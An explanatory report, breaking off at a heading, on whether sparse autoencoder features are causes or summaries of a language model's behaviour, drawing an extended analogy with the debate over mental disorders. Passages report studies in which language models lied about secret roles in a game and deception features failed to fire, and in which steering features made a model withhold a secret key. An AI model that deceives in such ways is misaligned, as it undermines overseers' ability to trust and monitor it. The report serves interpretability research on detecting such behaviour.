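# Are sparse features causes of a language model's behaviour or summaries of it?

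## What sparse features are and how they are tested

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and uses the last list to predict the next word. Nobody designed the numbers in between, and they are hard to interpret individually. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate neural network, to break them into parts that people can understand. They train it to rebuild the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. This set is the SAE's dictionary, and each direction in it is a feature. Researchers have labelled features for the Golden Gate Bridge, bugs in computer code and, more relevant to AI safety, deception.

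In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest of their dictionaries had about 34 million entries, and entry 25,989,927 is labelled "Descriptions of people fooling, tricking, or deceiving others". The label could mean that the model computes something like "someone is deceiving someone here" and uses the result in later steps to work out what to write. Or it could mean only that the feature sorts texts well, with high values on texts about trickery and low values on the rest. A feature can do that without affecting what the model writes, just as a household's postcode can predict its income without being the source of it.

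The two meanings can differ in practice. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave 38 language models a made-up party game in which lying about one's secret role was the easiest way to win, and every model lied at least once. The team looked at features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, while one about secrecy activated reliably. The samples were small (2 to 30 runs per model), and the team calls the findings preliminary. The labels could still be right, because a feature for *descriptions* of deception may activate correctly on novels and news reports but have nothing to do with a model's own lies.

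### What the numbers are

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it holds one list of numbers, called the activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer, the design behind most current language models, produces these lists. The list starts as a fixed code for the token. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds its result back in. The activation halfway up the stack is therefore the sum of the starting code and everything the earlier layers have added. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream, and say that layers "read from" and "write to" it.

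Once two layers have added to the sum, only the total remains, with no record of which layer added what. The individual positions in the list are not special either. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the layers to match without changing the model's behaviour. A direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the whole list which an activation can contain more or less of, is therefore a better candidate for a unit of meaning than a single position, such as the seventh number.

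Neurons, the individual computing units inside a layer, are another candidate, but mostly a poor one, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more quantities than it has neurons or dimensions, so the quantities have to share them. The condition for this, as given in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), is that the number of quantities present at any moment is far below the number of neurons, which is far below the number of quantities the model can represent.

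A small calculation shows how sharing can work. Suppose the activation is a sum of amounts $a_j$ along directions $v_j$ of length one. To recover amount $i$, take the dot product of the activation with $v_i$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes out the result:

$$v_i \cdot \sum_j a_j v_j = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot v_j)\, a_j$$

The first term is the correct value and the rest is interference. Suppose five directions are spread evenly around a circle in two dimensions. Neighbouring directions overlap by cos 72°, about 0.31, and the others by cos 144°, about −0.81. If only the first quantity is present, at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each of the two neighbours and −0.81 along the remaining two. A network can remove the negative values and the small positive ones with a simple threshold. If two neighbours are present together,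 both at strength 1, each reads 1.31 instead of 1. But if each quantity is present independently on one token in a hundred, a given pair occurs together on only one token in ten thousand, which is rare enough for the error to be tolerable.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed this kind of packing in small networks with artificial data, including a case where five quantities were packed into two dimensions. It remains a hypothesis for real language models. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues call it one hypothesised cause of neurons with several unrelated meanings in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). Templeton and colleagues, whose work builds on the hypothesis, acknowledge that it "still isn't that tested".

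Researchers who study superposition also call the packed quantities "features", but sharing the word implies that SAE dictionary entries are quantities the model itself uses, which is the point in dispute. To avoid assuming this, this report uses two terms. A feature is an entry in an SAE's dictionary, and a model's own variable is a quantity that the model computes and uses, whether or not any dictionary contains it.

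### How an SAE finds features

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, one can try to work backwards from many activations to the list. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* did so for a layer of 512 neurons and came out with more than 4,000 features. The method has three steps. Given an activation $x$, the SAE first computes a strength for every feature:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

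Here $w_i$ and $c_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. A feature "fires" when its strength is above zero. Next the SAE rebuilds the activation from the strengths, the features' directions $d_i$ and a constant list $b$, the bias:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

What is left over is the reconstruction error, $\varepsilon(x) = x - \hat{x}$. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following loss small, on average over a large stock of activations:

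$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises total strength, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. The formula takes every $d_i$ to have length one. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and multiply each strength by its length, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes another common design, TopK, which drops the penalty, keeps the K largest strengths and sets the others to zero. In SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features, fewer than 300 features fired on the average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

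A small numerical example shows the trade-off. Suppose the activation is $x = (3, 4)$, the dictionary holds the three directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and $b = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. We can describe $x$ mostly with $d_3$, or with a mixture of $d_1$ and $d_2$.

| | Direction 3 alone | Directions 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths $(f_1, f_2, f_3)$ | (0, 0, 4.5) | (2.5, 3.5, 0) |
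| Reconstruction | (2.7, 3.6) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| Error | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Sum of strengths | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Loss | 4.75 | 6.50 |

Using direction 3 alone, with a strength of 4.5, gives the lowest loss of any combination of the three. A strength of 5 would rebuild $x$ perfectly, but the loss would be 5, so the penalty makes a slightly lower strength better. The learned numbers could produce this answer with $w_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c_3 = -0.5$, which give a third strength of 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.5 = 4.5. Suitable weights for the other two directions give negative totals, which ReLU sets to zero.

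The activation (3, 4) might be the sum of (3, 0) from one layer and (0, 4) from another, written for unrelated reasons, or a single layer might have written all of it. The SAE's output is feature 3 at strength 4.5 either way, because the activation is the same. Feature 3 matches something the model did if one layer wrote (3, 4), but it is shorthand for two separate writes if two layers did. Training on many activations helps, because if the two writes often occur separately, using directions 1 and 2 will give a lower loss on other tokens. But Zhao notes that if two underlying quantities always occur together in the data, no training on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. The standard loss also has no term for what the language model goes on to do with the activation, so an SAE could reach a low loss on directions that no later layer reads.

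### Where the labels come from

Training gives each feature a direction and a rule for computing its strength, but no name. A person or a model has to examine the feature and label it afterwards, as happened with feature 25,989,927, labelled "deceiving others".

Researchers usually label a feature by running a large body of text through the language model and the sparse autoencoder, collecting the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and looking for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues show passages from the top 20 for each feature they discuss. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so language models write most labels. In the procedure Peng and colleagues describe, the labelling model receives some texts on which the feature is strong and some on which it is weak, and must name the concept that the strong ones share. A model can then mark further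 texts for that concept, and the label is scored by how well these marks agree with the feature's actual strengths.

Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about a thousand passages for each of four features, from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the passage) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). The labels fitted well when the features fired strongly, but less well when they fired weakly. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. High scores on this test show only that the concept is present when the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues found it much harder to measure whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present, which matters more to anyone who wants to use a feature to detect lying. The features labelled as deception failed in this second respect in DeLeeuw and colleagues' party game.

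Researchers can also label a feature by its effects. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) accept as evidence either what a feature fires on or what it causes the model to predict. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) selects its features by their effects. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it uses one layer's activation to reconstruct the output of a later layer. The experimenters gave a model prompts in which it could reveal or withhold a secret key, then raised or lowered one feature at a time by five times its original strength. They classed a feature as a deception feature if this flipped the answer between honest and deceptive, and found 112 such features. Two research groups can therefore both report "deception features" when one means features that fire on stories about swindlers and the other means features that change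 whether a model reveals a key.

### Watching a feature and changing it

Labels based on example texts that activate a feature rest only on observation. Templeton and colleagues warn that such examples "do not establish causal links" to behaviour, since a feature could respond reliably to something and still have no function in the model. To test whether a feature has a function, researchers change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

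Ablation removes a feature's contribution from the activation and lets the model continue. Steering adds to a feature's strength, or fixes it at a chosen value, in order to change the output. The arithmetic is the same for both. Split the activation into reconstruction and error, replace the strength $f_i(x)$ with a chosen value $s$, leave the error alone, and pass the result to the next layer. Everything cancels except the one feature:

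$$x' = x + (s - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

Setting $s = 0$ ablates a feature. In the example above, ablating feature 3 turns (3, 4) into (0.3, 0.4), leaving only the reconstruction error. Steering feature 3 to twice its strength gives (5.7, 7.6). Ablating feature 1 changes nothing because its strength was already zero. Ablation can therefore test only features that are active on the given text, while steering can also activate inactive ones.

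The experimenter then needs a number to compare before and after the edit. Marks and colleagues, studying grammar, use the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is" after a phrase such as "The teacher", and measure an ablation's effect as the change in that number. Zhao treats ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary for a behaviour on the texts tested, and steering as evidence that it can be sufficient in a given context. Both interpretations depend on the edit having changed the feature and nothing else that matters, which takes some work to establish.

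Templeton and colleagues tested one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet in two ways, first by observing when it fired and then by changing its strength. The feature fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, but noted that these observations did not show any effect on the model. When they set the feature to three times its highest observed strength, the model invented an error message for a program that had no error. When they set it to minus five times that maximum, the model read a faulty program and predicted the output that the corrected program would have given. These results are much better evidence that the feature is involved in how the model handles bugs, although the strengths used are far outside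 the range that occurs in normal use.

How strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to how much ablating it will change the model's output. Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball (Sacramento) and ablated the active features one by one. Only three of the ten strongest features were among the ten with the largest effects. A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, was in the top five by effect but 70th by strength. They acknowledge that they picked a somewhat favourable prompt, but across two prompts they examined in full, the correlation between a feature's strength and its ablation effect was about 0.12.

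Even a large effect shows only that the output depends on how much of a certain direction the activation contains. In the two-number example, that would be true of direction 3 whether one layer had written it or two. So a feature labelled "deception" could be one of the model's own variables, or it could be the SAE's summary of several things that tend to occur together. If it is a summary, it is unclear what anyone can learn or prevent by turning it up or down.

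## Are mental disorders common causes or networks of symptoms?

Psychologists and psychiatrists have a similar disagreement about mental disorders. People who sleep badly are often also tired and distracted and feel very guilty, and when enough of these problems occur together, a clinician diagnoses depression. Depression might be a hidden condition that causes all of them, or the problems might cause one another, in which case "depression" is only a name for the group. The first possibility resembles a "deception" feature that matches one of the model's own variables, and the second resembles one that only summarises several things. The psychiatric dispute is older, and its participants have worked out fairly precisely which questions observation can settle.

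### One hidden cause

*A network theory of mental disorders* (Borsboom, 2017) uses a lung tumour as the model case of a common cause. A patient coughs up blood, has chest pain and is short of breath. These symptoms feel different, but the tumour causes them all, and they fade if chemotherapy kills it. A doctor can therefore use the symptoms as evidence of the tumour, and then treat the tumour rather than the symptoms.

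Psychiatrists who think of depression this way expect to find a cause comparable to the tumour. De Boer, de Bruin and colleagues (2021), in *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders*, call this the traditional view and note that people who hold it often look for the cause in the brain. Former heads of the US National Institute of Mental Health, for example, predicted in *Science* that new diagnostics would probably redefine mental disorders as "brain circuit disorders".

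Psychologists express the idea statistically with a latent variable, which researchers infer from its effects because they can't observe it directly. *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to Charles Spearman, who proposed in 1904 that general intelligence affects people's scores on all kinds of mental tests. In a common-cause model, symptoms are independent among people with the same level of the latent variable. If two people are equally depressed and only one sleeps badly, that person is no more likely than the other to be tired. Symptoms correlate in the population only because some people are more depressed than others.

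So far nobody has found a common cause that explains a mental disorder's symptoms as a tumour can explain a cancer patient's. De Boer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 73 possible biological markers for obsessive-compulsive disorder, none of which was accurate enough to identify it. Patients with the same diagnosis also differ widely. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, requires at least five of nine symptoms for major depression, including either low mood or loss of interest. That allows 227 combinations, and two patients may share only one symptom. A common cause could still exist, since a tumour can also produce different symptoms in different people, and a cause can exist before anyone finds it. But these findings made some researchers wonder whether they were looking for the wrong kind of thing.

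### Symptoms that cause one another

Borsboom argues that the search failed because there is no hidden cause to find. Someone who sleeps badly gets tired and concentrates poorly, which can lead to mistakes and then to guilt, which may keep the person awake. These familiar links form a symptom network, a set of symptoms that cause one another directly. On this view, depression is the state of the whole network. As Marsman and colleagues put it, the symptoms are parts of the disorder rather than effects of it.

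Borsboom sets out the theory in five principles:

1. Interactions among several components characterise a disorder better than any single cause does.
2. These components are the symptoms that current diagnostic manuals list.
3. Symptoms cause one another directly. Insomnia causes fatigue, in the sense Borsboom intends, if changing someone's insomnia would change the probability that they are tired.
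4. Some symptoms are more tightly connected than others, and the tight groups are what clinicians know as depression, panic disorder and so on.
5. Strongly connected networks show hysteresis, meaning that the symptoms can keep one another going after whatever set them off has gone.

Borsboom admits that the second principle is strict and may be an idealisation. The theory also has to account for the many factors that matter in mental illness but aren't on the list of symptoms. Bereavement, chronic pain and inflammation belong to what Borsboom calls the external field, the conditions that act on symptoms from outside the network. The biological clock is part of the mechanism by which insomnia causes fatigue, so it belongs to the connection between those two symptoms.

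Borsboom offers several kinds of evidence for the third principle. Diagnostic manuals often require causal links between symptoms. A diagnosis of obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, requires that the obsessions drive the compulsions. Clinicians and patients also readily explain how one symptom leads to another. De Boer and colleagues reply that a causal story can make sense without being true, which seems fair, although losing sleep clearly does make people tired. It is harder to tell whether such links explain why the symptoms of depression occur together or only add a little to the effect of a common cause.

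### How a network gets stuck

The fifth principle is the most distinctive part of the theory. A bereavement can cause low mood, insomnia and fatigue. In a weakly connected network, these symptoms fade with time, which is how Borsboom describes normal grief. In a strongly connected network, they continue, and the person has a disorder.

A version of the model that Marsman and colleagues study shows why. The probability that symptom $i$ is present, given the current state of the others, is

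$$P(\text{symptom } i \text{ present}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(\mu + \sigma r_i)}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the number of other symptoms present minus the number absent, $\sigma$ is the strength of the connection between any two symptoms, and $\mu$ is the symptom's own tendency to be present. We can compare weak and strong connections using ten symptoms with $\mu = -1$, so that each would be uncommon on its own.

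| Probability that a symptom is present | Weak network ($\sigma = 0.05$) | Strong network ($\sigma = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| None of the other nine present | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| All of the other nine present | 0.25 | 0.99 |

Suppose a bereavement has brought on all ten symptoms and its direct effect has passed. In the weak network, each symptom has only a 0.25 probability of being present the next time it can change. As some symptoms disappear, the rest become less likely, and the person recovers. In the strong network, the probability is 0.99, so the symptoms persist. But a healthy person with the strong network is also very likely to stay healthy, because a symptom hardly ever appears when the others are absent. The strong network therefore has two stable states, and the person's history determines which one they are in.

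Borsboom thinks this explains why post-traumatic stress disorder outlasts the trauma and why the effects of childhood abuse continue long after the abuse ends. It's a possible explanation, but persistence alone is weak evidence for a network, because a common cause can also outlast its trigger, as an infection outlasts the contact that passed it on.

Hysteresis is also the part of the theory that applies least well to language models. The layers run once, in order, for each token, so later layers can't send anything back to earlier ones while the model is processing that token. A self-sustaining loop would have to go through the text the model has already written. The rest of the dispute doesn't depend on loops, and in both fields there is a question of whether one variable or several underlie a pattern.

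### Second diagnoses and treatment

Many people with depression also have an anxiety disorder, and the common-cause and network accounts explain this comorbidity differently. In an example from Marsman and colleagues, irritability and chronic worry are symptoms of generalised anxiety disorder, low mood and weight problems are symptoms of depression, and sleep problems are a symptom of both. On the common-cause account, two hidden conditions each cause their own symptoms, and both disturb sleep. If the two diagnoses occur together more often than chance, the hidden conditions must be related, perhaps through a shared cause.

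On the network account, worry disturbs sleep and poor sleep lowers mood. Poor sleep is a bridge symptom, through which problems spread from one group of symptoms to the other. Borsboom concludes that comorbidity is a normal feature of mental disorders and that better measurement won't remove it. This version is also testable. If sleep is the only bridge, worry and low mood should be unrelated among people who sleep equally well.

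The accounts also imply different treatments. If depression is like a tumour, the clinician should find and treat the underlying condition, which should improve all the symptoms. Borsboom instead distinguishes treatments that act on a symptom, on the external field or on the connections between symptoms. His example is a drug user who believes that other people can hear his thoughts and therefore stays at home, which helps to sustain the belief. Medication may suppress the delusion, and stopping drug use may remove its trigger. Cognitive behavioural therapy may weaken the connection between the delusion and his withdrawal by teaching him to live with the delusion without avoiding people.

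Borsboom expects lasting recovery to require a combination of treatments, and the ten-symptom network shows why. If a drug suppresses one symptom in the strong network while the other nine are present, each of those nine still has a 0.97 probability of being present at its next change. When the drug stops, the suppressed symptom has a 0.99 probability of coming back, so a treatment can suppress its target symptom without producing lasting recovery. Weakening the connections to 0.05 lets the whole pattern of symptoms decay.

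### Why correlations cannot decide

In an important case, no amount of data on who has which symptoms can show which account is right, because the two accounts imply exactly the same data.

Write $x_i = +1$ if symptom $i$ is present and $x_i = -1$ if it is absent, and let $s$ be the sum over all the symptoms. Consider a network in which every symptom affects every other equally strongly and none has any tendency of its own ($\mu = 0$). The probability of a pattern of symptoms $x$ is then

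$$P(x) \propto e^{\sigma s^2/2}$$

Multiplying out the square gives a constant plus an interaction term $\sigma x_i x_j$ for each pair of symptoms. Each pair that agrees (both present or both absent) therefore makes the pattern more likely, and each pair that disagrees makes it less likely.

Now let $\theta$ be a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma$. A standard result about normal distributions, which the mathematician Mark Kac applied to this model in the 1960s, is that the average of $e^{\theta s}$ over all values of $\theta$ equals $e^{\sigma s^2/2}$. We can therefore replace the square:

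$$P(x) \propto \text{average over } \theta \text{ of } \left( e^{\theta x_1} \times e^{\theta x_2} \times \cdots \times e^{\theta x_n} \right)$$

There are no longer any terms for pairs, and each factor contains only one symptom, so the symptoms are independent for any fixed $\theta$. Each is present with probability $e^{\theta}/(e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta})$. This is a common-cause model, with $\theta$ as the level of depression.

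Marsman and colleagues show that the levels of $\theta$ in the population follow a mixture of normal curves, one for each possible symptom total, rather than the single normal distribution we started with. This is because turning each factor into a probability means dividing it by $e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta}$, and the distribution of $\theta$ has to make up for that division. The mixture looks like a single bell curve when the connections are weak, but strong connections give it two humps, which a researcher could easily take for a healthy group and a depressed group.

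Three symptoms with $\sigma = 0.5$ illustrate the equivalence. The two patterns with all symptoms present or all absent each have weight $e^{2.25}$, about 9.49. The six mixed patterns each have weight $e^{0.25}$, about 1.28. The weights add up to 26.68, so the probability that all three symptoms are present is 9.49/26.68, or 0.36. If the symptoms were unrelated, it would be 0.125.

| | Network | Common cause |
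|---|---|---|
| All three symptoms present | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Second symptom present, in the whole population | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second symptom present, among people who have the first | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Second symptom present, after an experimenter forces the first on | 0.81 | 0.50 |

The two models would agree on the first three rows however many people we surveyed. They differ on the last row because forcing a symptom on people is different from finding people who already have it. In the network, keeping people awake makes them more likely to develop the other symptoms. Under the common cause, people who already sleep badly tend to have a high $\theta$, but keeping someone awake doesn't change $\theta$, and only $\theta$ affects the other symptoms. To change them all, the experimenter would have to change $\theta$. Setting it to −1, for instance, would lower every symptom's probability to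 0.12.

Marsman and colleagues conclude that experiments must play a central part in distinguishing the two accounts. They add that even experiments fail to do this if symptoms can affect the common cause. If months of lost sleep make the underlying depression worse, causing insomnia in someone will eventually change the other symptoms under both accounts.

*Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) shows that selection is a third way to produce the same data. Suppose the three symptoms are unrelated and all eight patterns are equally common. A study recruits everyone who has all of the symptoms or none of them, but only 13.5 percent of those with one or two. In this sample the probability of having all three is 1/(2 + 6 × 0.135), which is again 0.36. A real study that compared severely ill patients with healthy volunteers and left out mild cases could similarly find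 strong correlations between symptoms that don't affect one another or share a cause.

The equivalence also holds for networks with unequal connections. Marsman and colleagues show that any pairwise network of this kind has a matching latent-variable model, although it may need several latent variables. Different sets of latent variables can match the same network, so even if there are hidden causes, the data don't determine what they are.

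SAE training can have the same problem, as the example of the activation (3, 4) showed. But researchers have an advantage over psychiatrists because they can change a language model's activations directly and as often as they like.

### Which tests remain

Two models can fit equally well without being equally believable. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* (van Bork et al., 2021) argues that a restriction with a clear meaning in one model often has no clear meaning in an equivalent model. For example, a network theorist might hold that insomnia has no direct effect on guilt. An equivalent model with several latent variables can reproduce this only if the effects of those variables on insomnia and guilt cancel out exactly, and someone who believes in hidden causes would have no reason to expect that.

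Some restrictions can also be tested without an experiment. A partial correlation is the correlation between two symptoms after allowing for all the others. Van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp (2016) proved in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* that if symptoms vary by degree and have a single common cause, every partial correlation must be closer to zero than the ordinary correlation, but can't be exactly zero.

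If each of three symptoms correlates 0.8 with the common cause, for instance, any two of them correlate 0.64, and their partial correlation controlling for the third is 0.39. Suppose instead that insomnia causes fatigue and fatigue causes poor concentration, with a correlation of 0.64 at each link. Insomnia and poor concentration then correlate 0.41, but their partial correlation controlling for fatigue is zero, because insomnia affects concentration only through fatigue. A single common cause could produce these correlations only if fatigue correlated perfectly with it.

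Researchers can therefore test a sparse network, in which many pairs of symptoms have no direct connection, against a single common cause. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* proposes a test that compares how probable the observed data are under each. The test can't distinguish a fully connected network from a common cause. Also, a theorist who allows several common causes can explain many more patterns of correlation.

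The same proof weakens one of Borsboom's arguments. He cites analyses in which many pairs of symptoms remain associated after controlling for all the others, and calls this indirect evidence that they are causally connected. But a single common cause would leave every pair associated too, so the finding does not favour either explanation. Partial correlations that were zero, or had the opposite sign to the ordinary correlation, would be much better evidence against a single cause.

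Even people who are sure that symptoms have a common cause need experiments to find out what it does. Romeijn and Williamson (2018), in *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling*, consider a model in which depression causes both fear and loathing. The model has five unknown quantities, but a survey of the two feelings provides only three independent numbers. Suppose half the population is depressed. Fear and loathing might each occur in 80 percent of depressed people and 20 percent of others. Alternatively, fear might occur in 95 percent of depressed people and 5 percent of others, and loathing in 70 percent of depressed people and 30 percent of others. In both cases, 34 percent of the population has both feelings, 34 percent has neither, and 16 percent has each one alone. Depression has a much stronger effect on fear in the second case, but researchers could detect this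 difference only with something beyond a survey of the two feelings, such as an experiment that relieved depression.

### Do estimated networks replicate?

Tests based on partial correlations are useful only if researchers can estimate the correlations reliably. In 2017 Forbes, Wright, Markon and Krueger argued that symptom networks have limited replicability. Borsboom and colleagues responded with a reanalysis entitled "False alarm?", and Forbes's group then published further evidence for its view.

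Forbes and colleagues worried that partial correlations remove everything the symptoms have in common, which would be the most important part if there is a common cause. Waldorp and Marsman (2020), in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, reply that data with a single common cause would then produce a network with no connections, and we know that they don't. Van Bork and colleagues' proof supports this reply.

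I would not treat that reply as settling the matter of replication, though.

If nine symptoms each correlate 0.8 with a common cause, any two of them correlate 0.64, but their partial correlation, controlling for the other seven, is only 0.12. In a sample of 200 people, chance typically moves such an estimate by about 0.07. One study could therefore find a clear connection between insomnia and guilt and none between insomnia and fatigue, and the next study could find the reverse, although all the true values are equal. The network isn't empty, as Waldorp and Marsman point out, but its details may be unreliable in samples of that size.

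The two sides haven't agreed on how to measure reliability either. Steinley and colleagues proposed a way to check whether an estimated network could be due to chance. *Investigating the utility of fixed-margin sampling in network psychometrics* (Epskamp, Fried and colleagues, 2018) concluded that the method was "not up to the task". *The network approach to psychopathology* (Robinaugh, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 363 articles from the first decade of this research and recommended that researchers concentrate on finding robust phenomena and building formal theories to explain them.

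### Differences between people and changes within them

Most of these networks come from surveys of many people at one time, which creates a problem for both accounts. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that a latent variable can explain why people differ from one another without describing any process within a single person.

Suppose a gene variant raises the risk of both insomnia and guilt. Carriers will have more of both, which can explain why the two are correlated in the population. But if Anna starts sleeping badly in March and feels guilty by April, the variant can't explain the change, because her genes stayed the same. Her insomnia may have caused her guilt, or something else, such as losing her job, may have caused both. The correlation between people would be the same in either case.

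Networks have the same weakness. De Boer and colleagues note that a connection found by comparing people need not exist within any of them, and that most studies still don't follow individuals over time. A similar caution applies to features, because an SAE learns its dictionary from many texts. A feature might explain well how activations differ between texts but play no part in how the model produces a particular lie.

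In *Don't blame the model*, Bringmann and Eronen (2018) argue that the contrast between common-cause and network models is misguided. They say that common-cause models aren't inherently flawed and that there is no clear boundary between the two kinds. Borsboom's own theory partly supports this, because its external field can include a factor that acts on several symptoms at once, which is effectively a common cause of those symptoms. In one person, some symptoms might share a cause, others might affect each other directly, and insomnia might be affected in both ways.

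Bringmann and Eronen also object that the contrast has oversimplified the relationship between mental disorders and medical diseases, and has given researchers an unrealistic idea of how to test the network approach. They think it matters more whether a model is static, describing which symptoms occur together, or dynamic, describing how a person's state changes over time. This is good advice about what data to collect, but the original question still matters, because a clinician deciding whether to treat someone's insomnia needs to know whether doing so will improve their mood.

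### Treating one symptom

Clinicians can treat insomnia in people who are also depressed, though they can't switch a symptom on or off as cleanly as in the three-symptom example. If the symptoms form a network, treating the insomnia should improve the others too, but it shouldn't if they all come from a common cause that the treatment doesn't affect.

Several trials have found that treating insomnia also reduces depressive symptoms. *Effectiveness of app-based cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia* (2025) reports a trial in young people with insomnia and mild depressive symptoms, in which 354 used an app that delivered the therapy and 354 used a comparison app. On a scale from 0 to 27, average depression scores fell from 12.1 to 5.1 with the therapy and from 12.1 to 6.2 with the comparison app, an adjusted difference of 1.0 point. The result held when the researchers left out the question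 about sleep, so that question alone didn't account for it. Still, most of the fall occurred in both groups, so much of the improvement could have had other causes.

Larger effects appear in smaller or less tightly controlled comparisons. *Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Insomnia in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a trial in people with both insomnia and major depression. Of those who had individual insomnia therapy, 78 percent recovered from depression, compared with 17 percent of those who used self-help. But both groups were treated for insomnia, and regular meetings with a therapist might improve mood in other ways. *From Better Sleep to Improved Mood* (2026), a review, cites a study in which depressive symptoms fell by 57 percent, but also cites meta-analyses that find only a small to moderate effect.

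These results are hard to reconcile with a common cause unless insomnia treatment also affects that cause. *Does online insomnia treatment reduce depressive symptoms?* points out that insomnia therapy also encourages exercise, a regular routine and less gloomy thinking. Therapists use similar techniques to treat depression. The therapy is a fat-handed intervention, meaning that it changes other relevant variables besides its target. A cleaner test would use only the parts aimed directly at sleep. One of these is restricting the time a person spends in bed, and *Novel psychotherapies for insomnia* (2025) reports solid evidence that this works against insomnia on its own. A trial of that component could measure whether mood also improves, and whether it improves only after sleep does.

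In 2019, Blanken and colleagues introduced network intervention analysis, a way to study the order of such changes, using people with both insomnia and depression as their example. Researchers add the treatment to the symptom network as another variable. According to *Maintaining Outcomes of Internet-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, symptoms connected to the treatment count as direct effects, and symptoms connected only to those symptoms count as indirect effects. Using this method, Boschloo and colleagues found that Deprexis, an online treatment for depression, acted directly on guilt, concentration, fatigue and sleep.

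Random assignment makes it reasonable to conclude that the treatment caused the improvement, but not that improvement in one symptom caused improvement in another. Nobody randomly assigned people to sleep better while holding the rest of the treatment fixed, so the claim that better sleep then improved mood still depends on partial correlations, with the ambiguities described above.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

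Few methodologists now expect statistical fit to decide between the two accounts, and many use latent variables and networks as complementary tools. Whether symptoms share a common cause or cause one another is still unresolved. *Mental Health Professionals’ Attitudes Towards the Network Theory of Mental Disorders* (Schumacher and Kriston, 2026) describes the evidence for the network theory as "rather mixed". Two of the theory's more specific predictions still lack support: that strongly connected symptoms are especially important, and that successful treatment makes a person's network less connected.

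Schumacher and Kriston also asked 257 clinicians to rate statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The clinicians rejected the statement that most symptoms have little effect on one another (average −1.7) and were divided on whether most symptoms have the same underlying cause (−0.1). Yet they agreed that treatment should target the underlying cause of a disorder (1.5), and were much less enthusiastic about choosing targets the way the network theory recommends (0.5). Most were German psychotherapists, and about 70 percent hadn't heard of the theory, so the survey is better evidence of how clinicians think than of what disorders are. Their answers are consistent if a patient can have both an underlying cause and symptoms that make one another worse.

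## The view that features are causes

The realist view treats features as hidden causes of a model's behaviour, much as some people think of depression as a hidden common cause of its symptoms. On this view, the feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" corresponds to one of the model's own variables. Anthropic came close to saying this when it announced the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries in May 2024. Because changing features had changed the model's behaviour, the company concluded that they were probably "a faithful part of how the model internally represents the world". Templeton and colleagues were more careful in the paper behind the announcement, and wrote that they had no rigorous way to check this.

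The full argument runs as follows:

- The model represents concepts as directions in its activations and uses only a few of them at a time.
- A good dictionary recovers those directions.
- Changing a feature changes the model's behaviour in the way its label predicts.
- Therefore the features are variables that the model computes with.

The premises support one another, though they don't strictly prove the conclusion. If a dictionary recovers directions that the model has, the experiments on behaviour suggest that later layers use them. The experiments also make it more plausible that the dictionary found the right directions. Templeton and colleagues point out that they labelled the bridge feature from texts on which it fires, then steered it on texts where it was inactive. If the direction were arbitrary, the label would be unlikely to predict the result.

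### Do dictionaries recover the model's directions?

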